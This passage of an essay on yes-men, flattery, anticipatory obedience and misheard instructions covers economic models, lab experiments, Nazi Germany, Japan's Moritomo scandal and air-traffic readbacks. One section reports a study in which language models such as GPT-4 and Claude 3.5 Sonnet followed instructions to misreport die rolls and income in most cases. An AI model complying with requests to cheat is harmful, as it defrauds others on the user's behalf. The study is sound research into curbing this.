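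Their remedies differ from Prendergast's. The firm can have a committee evaluate employees, which weakens any one supervisor's influence, or replace the contest with individual contracts. It can also hold contests between employees who do similar work, so that their information overlaps. It may even need to make the prize for promotion bigger. In the published version, *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2013), Nyman and Cummins found that the threat of yes-men can push the strength of incentives, and the effort people put into gathering information, either down to zero or above the efficient level. A firm that suspects it has yes-men therefore can't assume that it should cut the rewards.

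People also slant their advice when they don't need to guess anyone's private opinion. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is better. If the decision-maker rejects every project, however, she still gets something and the adviser gets nothing. The paper gives a small numerical example, which the museum can illustrate.

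Suppose the trustees can pay for a blockbuster exhibition, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, or a refurbishment, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. They can also keep the money, which is worth 5.2 to them. Only the curator knows what each project is really worth. The refurbishment looks better on average, at 5 against 4 for the exhibition.

If the curator always recommends the better project, the trustees learn that the blockbuster is worth 7 when the curator recommends it. When the curator recommends the refurbishment, they learn only that the blockbuster is a dud. They still value the refurbishment at 5 and keep the money, so an honest curator can never get a refurbishment approved.

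Instead, with these numbers, the curator recommends a blockbuster worth 1 a third of the time when the refurbishment is worth 4. Because he recommends fewer of the poor refurbishments, the average value of those he recommends rises to exactly 5.2, and the trustees accept a quarter of them. They accept every blockbuster he recommends. If keeping the money were worth more than 5.5, he couldn't persuade them to accept anything.

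Che and colleagues call this pandering. It persists, to a lesser degree, even when the decision-maker commits in advance to the best decision rule available without payments. The curator's problem is that he and everyone else know what will be easy to sell. This may be the more common problem in organisations where bosses announce their views, as the bosses in *Why Yes Men* do.

### Hiring someone who disagrees

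If agreement is so easy to get, a boss might do better with an adviser who thinks she is wrong. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) examines this in a model where the adviser and the boss want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and he can hide what he finds but can't fake it. All the available advisers are equally able, so one who disagrees brings no fresh ideas or special skill.

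An adviser who disagrees with the boss works harder to find evidence, partly because he expects it to persuade her. He also needs evidence to avoid suspicion. The boss knows that he would hide evidence against his own opinion, so if he reports nothing, she suspects that he found some and moves further from his view. Che and Kartik illustrate this with Galileo, who was sure that the Earth moved and had to persuade people who thought this absurd. He came up with the argument that someone shut inside a smoothly sailing ship can't tell that it is moving.

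The drawback is that the adviser hides some evidence. Che and Kartik still find that the best adviser holds at least a slightly different opinion from the boss, because when the disagreement is small, the extra effort outweighs the negligible harm from hidden evidence. An adviser who merely wants a slightly different outcome doesn't bring this benefit, because he doesn't expect the evidence to shift the boss's decision his way.

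Che and Kartik's model makes different assumptions about evidence and pay from Prendergast's, in which workers hide their disagreements, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Che and Kartik's boss can judge for herself what the evidence means, and she doesn't pay the adviser according to what he finds. A boss who hires a dissenter and then gives him a bonus for sounding right probably loses the benefit of hiring him.

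### Flattery in the laboratory

This theory would matter little if people at work were more honest than it assumes. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested 500 students in Lyon. The students first rated a naive painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the legalisation of illegal immigrants, each from 1 to 100. The experimenters then made 125 of them managers and the other 375 workers.

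In each round, three workers learned their manager's opinion on one of the four topics and answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager, who earned a fixed wage, gave one worker 10 points and the others 5. She could look at their scores and opinions before deciding. In two versions, workers could change their stated opinion after seeing the manager's. In one of these, a random draw decided who got the 10 points, so flattery was useless.

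When a worker and manager initially disagreed, the worker moved towards the manager's opinion in 57 percent of cases if she controlled the money, and in 32 percent if she didn't. Workers adopted her exact opinion in 11 percent of cases when she controlled the money and in 5 percent when she didn't. The extra 5 points were worth about 28 cents.

Even when the other person had no power to reward them, people moved towards that person's opinion 32 percent of the time. Changing how people are paid won't remove that part of conformity.

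Flattery also worked. When workers could change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the larger payment by about 10 percentage points, while having the best score raised it by about 35. In a version where workers could not change their opinions, having the closest opinion raised the chance by about 22 points. Managers evidently discounted agreement that they knew might be fake, but they did not ignore it.

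The managers also differed a good deal. Of the 71 whose choices Robin and colleagues could classify, 21 responded only to scores, 24 to scores and opinions, 11 only to opinions, and 15 to neither. A worker who didn't know which kind of manager he had could reasonably flatter her just in case.

The researchers tried three remedies. Charging workers 1 point to change their opinion raised the share who kept it unchanged from 37 to 64 percent. Tying managers' pay to workers' scores made managers reward the best performer more often. When one worker was clearly ahead, they did so in 84 percent of cases, up from 68. Giving all three workers the same, longer quiz made their scores more comparable and led managers to give performance more weight. But neither of these last two changes reduced the workers' flattery.

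Robin and colleagues note that their experiment differs from Prendergast's theory. A manager's taste in reggae has nothing to do with the quiz, so workers changed their answers to be liked, not to match an estimate of something important. The participants were students playing for small sums with strangers. A real employee might take more care over a forecast than over a painting, and would have more money at stake and more time to learn what the boss thinks. The experiment is good evidence that many people will change a stated opinion to gain a small advantage, but poor evidence of how far an engineer would move a safety estimate.

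Robin and colleagues also cite a survey of 302 senior executives at large American companies, in which 84 percent said there was favouritism in promotions at their company and 23 percent admitted practising it. The survey's definition of favouritism included rewarding people for their ideology or on gut instinct, so it is broader than rewarding agreement.

### Whether the truth comes out in time

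Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects that markets take care of the problem because companies that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Governments face little or no such discipline, so he thinks the real yes-men are there.

A subordinate has less reason to lean towards the boss's opinion when the right answer soon becomes known. In Prendergast's model, the boss compares her assistant's report with her own opinion because she will get no better evidence. If the right answer emerges before she pays the bonus, she can reward accuracy instead, and the assistant has no reason to care what she thinks. This fits Nyman and Cummins's finding that yes-men appear when little information arrives later.

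But many business decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. The museum will find out how many people came at £15, but not how many would have come at £11. If the exhibition makes a reasonable profit, the director will probably conclude that her instinct and her assistant's research were both sound. A company's accounts also combine the results of thousands of decisions, so a firm can survive years of flattery about one product if it sells enough of another, and its competitors may have the same problem with flattery.

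Bankruptcy can also come too late. Closing the hospital with the dosing alarms would punish the programmer's mistake, but it wouldn't help the patients already harmed.

The distinction between companies and governments is therefore less useful than Block suggests. A state weather service learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right, while a private firm that designs a store for nuclear waste may wait centuries to learn whether its estimates were right. It matters more whether the facts become known in time to affect anyone's pay, and whether anyone can tell which report they contradict.

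### Loyalty and competence in dictatorships

Dictators have another reason to put up with poor advice, because a capable adviser may help to overthrow them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined this problem in "Dictators and Their Viziers", which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin argues that dictators generally prefer less competent but more loyal people because competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner. The weaker a dictator's hold on power, and the more he fears what will happen to him after he leaves office, the more competence he will give up for loyalty. Sonin's example is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional military leaders with men who had helped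 him found the Nazi Party.

Sonin also argued that the model explained why members of Russia's election commission lacked basic mathematical and statistical skills, and why Vladimir Putin seemed fed up with the inadequate information his subordinates gave him. It might also explain why several ministers publicly criticised a law on which members of parliament kept quiet. Ministers have more responsibility, so a ruler has to choose them for more than their loyalty.

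These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because incompetent officials are easy to find in autocracies and exist in democracies too. A proper test would check whether appointments get worse as rulers become less secure. Sonin himself calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

Later researchers have changed what the subordinate can do. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival, while also doing another job such as running economic policy. In a model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the subordinate can attempt a coup to take the dictator's place.

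A ruler who hires less able people for their loyalty can also expect to hear more agreement, even if they flatter less. If the museum director replaced her assistant with a devoted but less able one, whose research had an error variance of 9, the report that paid best would rise from £15 to about £17.20. But the assistant's honest best estimate would also rise, from £11 to £15, because somebody who knows so little has good reason to trust the boss. He would add only about £2.20 to get the bonus, compared with £4 for the abler assistant.

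## Unspoken wishes, vague orders and who takes the blame

When a boss asks a question, a yes-man slants the answer to please her. Subordinates also act when she hasn't asked for anything, because a remark, a mood or a known enthusiasm seems to show what she would like. They are sometimes right, but at other times she was only making conversation.

### Small talk and strict instructions

Sutton (2018), in *How Bosses Waste Their Employees’ Time*, describes what he and his Stanford colleague Huggy Rao call "executive magnification", in which people eager to please a leader react far more strongly to the leader's words than the leader intended. In one story, a chief executive remarked at a breakfast meeting that there were no blueberry muffins. He wasn't especially fond of them, but his staff sent everyone who hosted him strict instructions to provide them. It took him years to find out why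 there were piles of muffins wherever he went.

Sutton heard this story from another executive and calls it "perhaps apocryphal". In *Innovation 2.0*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, he tells it without that warning and describes the man as the new head of one of the ten largest companies in America. Like the Hoover story, it seems to have been embellished in retelling.

Sutton's better example comes from his own research in the 1980s. The chief executive of 7-Eleven, the convenience store chain, met a rude clerk and came back to the office angry. His subordinates launched a courtesy campaign with training, contests and a draw in which a store manager won a million dollars. Sutton helped evaluate it and found virtually no relationship between a store's courtesy and its sales. After a couple of years and several million dollars, the chief executive realised that his outburst had started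 a campaign he never wanted, and he ended it.

The people who react like this may be behaving sensibly. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a one in 20 chance that the muffin remark was a real wish. Ignoring a real wish would cost him £2,000 in lost goodwill, and arranging the muffins takes £5 worth of his time. He expects to lose £100 by doing nothing, so he arranges the muffins. From then on the company, not the assistant, pays for muffins at every meeting. People will act on weaker hints when they personally lose less by guessing wrong.

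Bosses are badly placed to notice the hints they give, and they can't correct a misleading hint they don't know they gave. Sutton (2010), in *What Great Leaders Do*, explains that subordinates watch the boss closely while the boss pays them little attention. In one office, a secretary shocked an executive vice-president by asking when the layoffs were coming, because the plan was a secret. His staff had guessed it because they knew the company was short of money and had noticed, though he had not, that he looked at his shoes when he had bad news.

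People misjudge their influence for reasons besides rank. The social psychologist Vanessa Bohns and her colleagues had participants predict how many strangers would agree to a favour, then ask them. The participants predicted too few, even when the favour was slightly unethical, such as writing in a library book. People asking for a favour tend to think about how much trouble it is and forget how awkward it is to refuse. The experiments used direct requests, so they can't show how often people mistake a passing remark for a request. But refusing a boss is usually more awkward than refusing a stranger.

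Sutton advises leaders to add, "Please don't do anything, I am just thinking out loud." This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it works only if the leader notices that she has said something a subordinate might act on. Nobody knows how often subordinates act on such remarks, because the ones that everyone ignored or understood perfectly don't become stories.

In the podcast version of the muffin story, someone wrote in the chief executive's notes that he "prefers blueberry muffins". This recorded a guess as a fact, and the hosts took it as an instruction. They didn't have to guess what he wanted, and they had no way of knowing that someone else had guessed.

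### Working towards the Führer

*Anticipatory obedience* means carrying out a superior's presumed wish before being ordered to. Historians have examined it most closely in Nazi Germany, where it helped to drive persecution and mass murder. Ian Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) takes its title from a speech that Werner Willikens, a senior agriculture official, gave in February 1934. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate from above everything he intended to do, so everyone had a duty to work towards the Führer "along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who made mistakes would notice soon enough, while anyone who got it right would one day be rewarded by "the sudden legal confirmation of his work".

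Hitler left his officials to guess much of what he wanted. Kershaw counts only one major policy document that Hitler composed between 1933 and 1945, a 1936 memorandum on the economy. Hitler at first gave copies to two people, neither of them his economics minister. He usually issued his occasional directives on civilian matters by word of mouth through an intermediary, and Kershaw calls them "delphic", or obscure. In October 1938 the head of the Reich Chancellery had to beg for an appointment to discuss urgent business that had been piling up since early September.

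Rivalry made officials act on such hints more aggressively. After Germany annexed parts of Poland, Hitler said he asked only that his regional party chiefs there be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, hated each other's success and competed in brutality to report complete Germanization as soon as possible. Kershaw notes that this was allegedly the opposite of what Hitler wanted.

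Suppose a museum director wants a 10 percent cut but tells five department heads only that the museum should be "leaner". Their guesses are right on average but vary, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each proposes the cut he thinks she wants, and she approves the largest. If the guesses follow a normal distribution, the largest of the five will average 14.7 percent, although nobody has exaggerated. A clearer instruction that reduced the standard deviation to 1 point would lower that average to 11.2 percent.

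If the department heads take the winning proposal as the new sign of what she wants, the winning cut next year will average 19.3 percent. The cuts grow because she always chooses the boldest plan, and vagueness makes each increase larger. If she had always chosen the most cautious plan, the cuts would have shrunk.

According to *Working towards the Führer*, a review in the London Review of Books, Hitler let party officials push ahead in different directions, waited, and then backed one side, "generally opting for the more radical course". In *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Ascherson describes him watching a policy emerge from an underling and then adopting it as his own "irrevocable decision".

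Kershaw's most detailed example is Greiser, who ran the Warthegau, a region of annexed Poland. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret, might cause unrest and would help foreign propaganda. They thought they needed to consult Hitler. In November Greiser wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that he did not believe Hitler needed to be asked again, because Hitler had told him at their last discussion about the Jews to use his own judgement.

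Greiser had treated permission to murder one group as permission to murder another. He had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews in the region. He was close enough to power to have the question put to Hitler, but he argued against it. Asking makes sense for a subordinate who is honestly unsure what his leader wants, but one who already has the answer he prefers risks losing it by asking.

Many of the officials who acted on Hitler's presumed wishes wanted the same things he did or had other motives, which weakens any account that treats them as people guessing at somebody else's wishes. Kershaw's examples include businessmen who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry and people who denounced their neighbours to the secret police to settle private quarrels. These people treated Hitler's presumed wishes as permission, and they advanced his aims whether or not they cared about them.

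Peter Longerich, another historian of the period, thinks this picture gives Hitler too small a part. In a 2002 review, also called *Working Towards the Führer*, he argued that Kershaw's biography somewhat underestimated Hitler's personal power and focused on his symbolic role at the expense of his part in decisions. When his own biography came out, Longerich told the Reuters reporter Chambers (2015) that Hitler was "more closely involved in individual decisions than previously thought". According to *Hitler*, a review in The Irish Times, Longerich writes in that book that policy in Poland was murderous from the start and followed Hitler's explicit instructions.

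Nobody has found a written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews, and the two historians also explain this differently. *Holocaust from the ground up* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008) summarises Kershaw's view that high officials were acting on Hitler's tirades and his often repeated wish, not on direct orders passed down a chain of command. Longerich argues in *Der ungeschriebene Befehl* ("The Unwritten Order", 2001) that the Nazis preferred to give instructions orally because the killing was a secret operation. The book is based on reports he prepared for the defence in a libel case brought by the Holocaust denier David Irving, and he warned that deniers use the lack of a written order as a pretext.

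Kershaw and Longerich disagree less than it seems, at least about Poland. Kershaw, too, describes Hitler calling for brutal methods in a "racial struggle" that the law was not to restrain. Officials there did not have to guess the direction or whether there were limits. They chose the methods, the timetable and often the next group of victims. If Longerich is right, they chose less of this than Kershaw thought, and Hitler ordered more of it. Neither account reduces Hitler's responsibility or excuses the officials.

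### A land sale in Osaka

The Japanese word *sontaku* means acting on a powerful person's unspoken wishes. Carlson (2020) links it to an older idea in political science, that officials act according to how they expect a superior to react. The word was obscure until 2017, when a scandal over a school made it one of Japan's buzzwords of the year.

Moritomo Gakuen ran a kindergarten in Osaka that taught patriotism and pre-war ideals. It wanted to build an elementary school, and Akie Abe, the wife of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, agreed to be honorary principal. Moritomo leased a plot of state land from the Finance Ministry's regional bureau. Appraisers had valued the land at 956 million yen, but after builders found industrial waste there, the bureau sold it to Moritomo for 134 million, a discount of 86 percent.

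The price became public in February 2017. Abe told parliament that he would resign as prime minister and as a lawmaker if he or his wife turned out to have been involved in the sale. In March the head of the school, Yasunori Kagoike, told foreign reporters that he did not think Abe had intervened directly. He thought Finance Ministry officials had done the sontaku. The interpreters struggled with the word, and one at first gave the impression that Abe or his wife had been reading between the lines.

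Kagoike was an unreliable witness. He had given different authorities different estimates of his building costs, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison for subsidy fraud. He also claimed that Abe had donated a million yen to the school through his wife, which Abe denied and Kagoike could not prove.

In 2018 the Asahi newspaper reported that ministry officials had altered 14 documents about the sale before giving them to lawmakers. The officials had removed references to Abe, his wife and four other politicians from his party. That March Toshio Akagi, an official in the regional bureau, killed himself. He left a note in which he wrote that he had helped doctor the records on orders from superiors at the ministry in Tokyo.

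The ministry investigated itself and admitted nearly 200 alterations, according to Carlson. It put much of the blame on Nobuhisa Sagawa, the former head of the bureau responsible for state property, and found that others had changed the documents to match his answers in parliament. About 20 officials faced penalties such as pay cuts. Sagawa testified that neither Abe nor his office had played any role, but he would not explain how the alterations came about, because he was under criminal investigation. Prosecutors decided that the evidence was too weak to charge anyone over the alterations.

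In April 2025, the ministry gave Akagi's widow, Masako, the first 2,200 pages of the files she had requested, as Jiji Press reported in *Part of "Moritomo Documents" Disclosed to Widow of MOF Official*. The seventh and probably last release, on 14 April 2026, brought the total to about 140,000 pages. That release contained no specific instructions from Sagawa, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Finance Ministry Discloses Last Set of Moritomo Papers* (2026), and Masako said, "I couldn't know anything I wanted to know."

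The discount, the alterations and the order to Akagi are well established, but the sontaku is not. The waste gave the bureau an ordinary reason to lower the price, though not necessarily by that much, and Carlson points out that critics used the word "sontaku" without direct evidence of misdeeds. Jiji Press reports that the tampering began after Abe's promise to resign. That promise made any mention of his wife in the files dangerous to him, and an official could have seen this without being told. The timing is consistent with sontaku, but it doesn't prove it or show that Abe wanted the files changed.

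Akagi received an order in Osaka, so he did not have to guess what his superiors wanted. The order may have begun in Tokyo as a guess by somebody above him about what the prime minister needed or what would please Sagawa.

In another case from the same year, leaked papers from the Education Ministry mentioned the "prime minister's intention" to speed up approval of a veterinary school run by a friend of Abe's. An official who hears such a phrase from a colleague can't easily tell whether the prime minister said it, hinted at it or knew nothing about it. People named in the papers said the notes were inaccurate or invented, but the ministry's former top official said they were genuine and that Abe's office had intervened.

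Japanese officials had good reason to pay attention to such phrases. In 2014 the government created a bureau that let the prime minister and his chief cabinet secretary oversee hundreds of senior appointments, which individual ministries had controlled before. Carlson suggests this encouraged officials to look to the prime minister's office instead of their own ministries. It also made sontaku easy to allege and hard to disprove, since a leader can't prove he never hinted.

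### Cheating without saying so

Nobody can rerun the historical cases with a boss who gives clearer orders, but *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports something close to that. In its 13 experiments, people could profit from a lie, and the researchers varied how precisely those people had to spell out the lie to a machine.

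Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Reporting honestly would earn them about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave a machine a rule for each of the six outcomes, such as "if it lands on 2, report 2". A third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, which were honest, somewhat dishonest or all sixes. The last group only set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

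The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method the researchers offered.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
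| By choosing training examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a broad goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Honesty fell by 20 points when people delegated the reports using explicit rules, even though they had to write down every lie. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. Honesty fell by another 60 points when people set a dial instead of writing rules.

The dial may make the fall in honesty look larger than it was. If only the accuracy end counted as honest, people choosing at random would look honest one time in seven, or 14 percent, which is close to the actual figure. But random choices would also put only 14 percent of people at the profit end. At least a third of those who cheated chose that end, so most of them can't have been turning the dial at random.

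Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, meaning that people can claim, even to themselves, that they never asked for the cheating. People who turn the dial towards profit can think of themselves as wanting more money and leave the machine to work out how to get it. Only a few cents were at stake, so hardly anyone can have been preparing a defence for an investigator. A boss may therefore be vague because it spares her from thinking about what she is asking for, without planning to deceive anyone.

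The researchers then looked at the recipients of the instructions. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language for a human agent and for an AI model, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than humans in this task. The difference was significant but small in a later task about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans to declare 85.0 percent.

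Human agents obeyed instructions to cheat less often than GPT-4 did, though both followed more than 96 percent of honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, humans complied 42 percent of the time in the die task and GPT-4 93 percent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Most of the human agents gave up a bonus by refusing. In a separate test on the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent.

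These refusals show that a person in the middle of a chain can stop a bad request. But they came from strangers who lost only a small bonus. Akagi's superiors could affect his whole career, so refusals are likely to be rarer in an office.

Köbis and colleagues also added warnings for the models: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The explicit ban in the user's message worked best, cutting the odds of full cheating (the chance of complying with the request to cheat divided by the chance of not complying) by more than 99 percent in the die task and about 94 percent in the tax task. In the tax task, the specific reminder made no clear difference when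 it was in the background instructions.

The research began in 2022 and all four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. GPT-4, the oldest, was the easiest to restrain, so newer models did not necessarily behave better. The findings about the people giving instructions should stay relevant for longer, because they depend less on what the models can do.

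In a supplementary experiment without instructions, participants chose an agent after seeing its earlier reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A boss who can choose subordinates by their record may therefore never need to hint at what she wants.

### Telling an accident from an arrangement

Most vague instructions are probably accidents. People are busy, they overrate how clear they have been, and they forget that anyone is listening. But vagueness can also be convenient, because it lets a boss take credit for a guess that turns out well and disown one that turns out badly. In the London Review of Books, Ascherson describes Hitler disowning followers when it suited him tactically. He recounts that after the pogrom of November 1938, many Germans said the Führer surely had not intended it. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had instigated the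 pogrom, but parts of his diary found later show that Hitler approved the most radical measures.

An investigator can learn a lot from how the boss reacted on finding out what subordinates had done. The head of 7-Eleven stopped the courtesy campaign. Hitler repeatedly adopted what his subordinates had started, which taught them to do more of it. The timing of a reward also matters. After Sagawa defended the government's position in parliament, he became head of the National Tax Agency, which some people saw as a reward. But he was promoted before the altered documents became public, so the promotion alone can't show that whoever promoted him knew about them or approved.

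It also helps to compare the suspicious instruction with the boss's ordinary ones. A manager who is vague about everything probably isn't doing it to avoid blame. One who gives exact written instructions about budgets, and is vague only when a task might be illegal, needs to explain the difference. Hitler's case is mixed by this test. He neglected much routine civilian business, and Kershaw doesn't think he created the disorder deliberately. But from the middle of the war he intervened directly and often in military matters, so he could give clear orders when he wanted to.

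The absence of a written order is strong evidence that none was given only if the order would probably have been written down and kept. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that a bureau chief ordered subordinates to alter records, and then they find no such order in the files. If an order from him would have left a record there 80 percent of the time, the chance that he gave one falls to about 17 percent. If it would have left a record only 10 percent of the time, because he gave sensitive instructions by telephone, the chance falls only to about 47 percent. The 140,000 pages that Masako Akagi received may therefore be weak evidence about Sagawa's role, unless somebody can establish how he normally gave instructions.

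A boss may have to answer for what subordinates did in her name even if she knew nothing about it, because she decides whom to promote and how easy it is to ask her a question. In June 2018, after the finance ministry had falsified documents, Abe said that he felt his responsibility as head of the government "acutely" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference on Disciplinary Measures*, 2018). He said political responsibility meant making sure that such a thing never happened again, and he wanted Taro Aso to lead that work, although Aso was the minister in charge of the ministry.

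Subordinates who act on a guess are still responsible for what they do, since "he would have wanted it" is a statement about their own beliefs. A middle manager who hears a hint and passes it down as an order has a further responsibility, because he may be the only person who knows that the order started as a guess. The people below him can't question a guess they don't know about.

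## Catching a wrong guess before it does harm

The person who makes a wrong guess often doesn't know it was a guess. In the 1990s, a flight crew asked air traffic control for permission to fly straight to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but one of the pilots heard "when able", which would have meant yes. The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the mistake. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) includes this among 386 incident reports, and many of the pilots involved were certain they had heard what they expected to hear.

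Until somebody checks, a wrong guess looks the same as a right one to both sides. The pilot and the controller both thought the controller had given a clear answer, so telling them to ask when they were unsure wouldn't have helped.

### When a question is worth its cost

A subordinate should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from asking. If a question takes one hour of people's time and a mistake would waste 40 hours, he should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent.

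This assumes that asking would always expose a mistake. If it would expose only half of mistakes, the threshold doubles to 5 percent. The threshold also rises, from 2.5 to 10 percent, if he has spent 30 of the 40 hours when he thinks of asking, because only ten are left to save. For the hospital's dosing alarms, where a mistake might do harm worth thousands of hours, the threshold is so low that the programmer should always ask.

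People ask far less often than this because they calculate differently. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 40 hours and the true chance of one is 12 percent. Asking would then save 4.8 hours on average and take one hour, half of it the assistant's and half the director's. But the assistant puts the chance at 4 percent, and he would bear only ten of the 40 hours, with the museum bearing the rest. He therefore expects asking to save him 0.4 hours. It would take half an hour of his time, and he would give up another hour to avoid looking slow, so he doesn't ask.

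| What changes | Loss he expects to bear | Cost of asking, to him | Does he ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 hours | 1.5 hours | No |
| He knows the true chance of a mistake | 1.2 hours | 1.5 hours | No |
| Asking no longer makes him look slow | 0.4 hours | 0.5 hours | No |
| Both of these | 1.2 hours | 0.5 hours | Yes |
| He bears the whole loss | 1.6 hours | 1.5 hours | Yes, just |

A compulsory check is a better solution than making a subordinate bear the whole loss from a wrong guess. Full liability works in theory, but it also gives him a strong reason to hide any mistake he discovers later. With a compulsory check, he checks even when he has no doubts, and he doesn't look slow because everyone else has to do it too.

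### The price of speaking up

Asking about an unclear instruction is mildly bad news for the boss, since it suggests that she didn't explain herself clearly. Admitting halfway through a job to having misunderstood it is worse news. Psychologists have studied the reluctance to pass on bad news since 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

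Rosen and Tesser tested whether bad news alone was enough to keep people quiet. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other explanations, such as the recipient's past treatment of the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for telling. People are therefore reluctant to deliver bad news even without a threat of punishment, and a boss who can punish them adds to that reluctance.

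*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* tested this on people who would probably never meet the recipient, using postcards deliberately "lost" on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people forwarded more good news than bad, except in Madrid. When it was unimportant, the kind of news made no difference.

Psychologists disagree about whom the silence protects. Earlier work suggested that messengers worry about how they will look, but the results of *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, better fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient. People were more reluctant to give bad news than good, and it didn't matter whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. If this also holds at work, a manager won't get much more candour by inviting staff to email her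 instead of knocking on her door.

Messengers have good reason to worry about their reputation. Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard ran 11 experiments in which people received good or bad news, or imagined receiving it, from someone who clearly had no control over it. The Psychologist reports that participants thought less of those who brought bad news. An assistant who tells the director that her instruction makes no sense can expect a worse reaction, since he is also criticising her.

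Most of this research involves strangers or acquaintances, so we can't use it to estimate how many problems employees keep from their managers. In 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for cases where many employees know about a problem but don't tell their superiors. They argued that managers discourage bad news when they fear criticism and assume that staff are out for themselves. Employees then talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken didn't measure this, but their theory explains how employees can stay silent even after the manager who caused the silence has left.

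People also soften bad news instead of withholding it, and the softening compounds as the news goes up. Suppose a project is ten weeks late and each of three managers takes a fifth off the figure before passing it on. The director hears that the project is about five weeks late. Each manager may think he was being tactful, and none of them has said anything wildly untrue.

### Saying it back

Air traffic control requires at least one side to check for misunderstandings. A controller gives a clearance, such as permission to climb to a certain height, and the pilot repeats it (the *readback*). The controller listens for mistakes (the *hearback*). AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* points out that under American guidance, pilots "should" read back the important parts, whereas controllers must ensure that what they hear is correct.

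Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, measured how often controllers correct pilots who read an instruction back wrongly. Their ten hours of recordings from June 2016 contained 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots made nine readback errors (0.77 percent), and controllers corrected seven of them, leaving about one uncorrected error for every 585 instructions. Eight of the nine errors involved a radio frequency and one an altitude.

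Nine errors are too few to show how often controllers miss one. With two misses in nine errors, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 60 percent. Cardosi and colleagues report that in earlier recordings, controllers corrected 66 percent of readback errors on average. The rate was 89 percent for aircraft cruising between airports and 50 percent for aircraft moving on the ground.

Air traffic controllers miss errors in pilots' readbacks partly because the errors are rare. More than 99 percent of readbacks are correct, so a controller expects the next one to be correct. The controller may also be planning another instruction while listening. In one report, a pilot who had been told to climb to 10,000 feet and turn after 3,000 read back "13" for the climb and "2" for the turn. The controllers corrected the turn but missed the error in the climb altitude.

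The 386 incident reports describe 407 errors that got past this check. They can't show how common such errors are, because people file these reports voluntarily and usually only when something has gone wrong. In 47 percent of the errors, the pilot repeated the clearance wrongly and the controller didn't notice. In another 25 percent, the pilot didn't read the clearance back. One copilot thought full readbacks cluttered the frequency, so he answered "Roger" to a clearance meant for another aircraft. His plane went onto the runway, and an incoming aircraft had to abandon its landing.

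In another 18 percent, it was usually the controller who made the mistake. One controller meant to give a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. In such errors, the pilot correctly repeats the wrong instruction, and the controller doesn't notice the mistake. A readback gives the speaker a second chance to hear his own words. The museum director might have noticed her mistake if the assistant had replied, "So I'll cut everyone inactive out of the list?"

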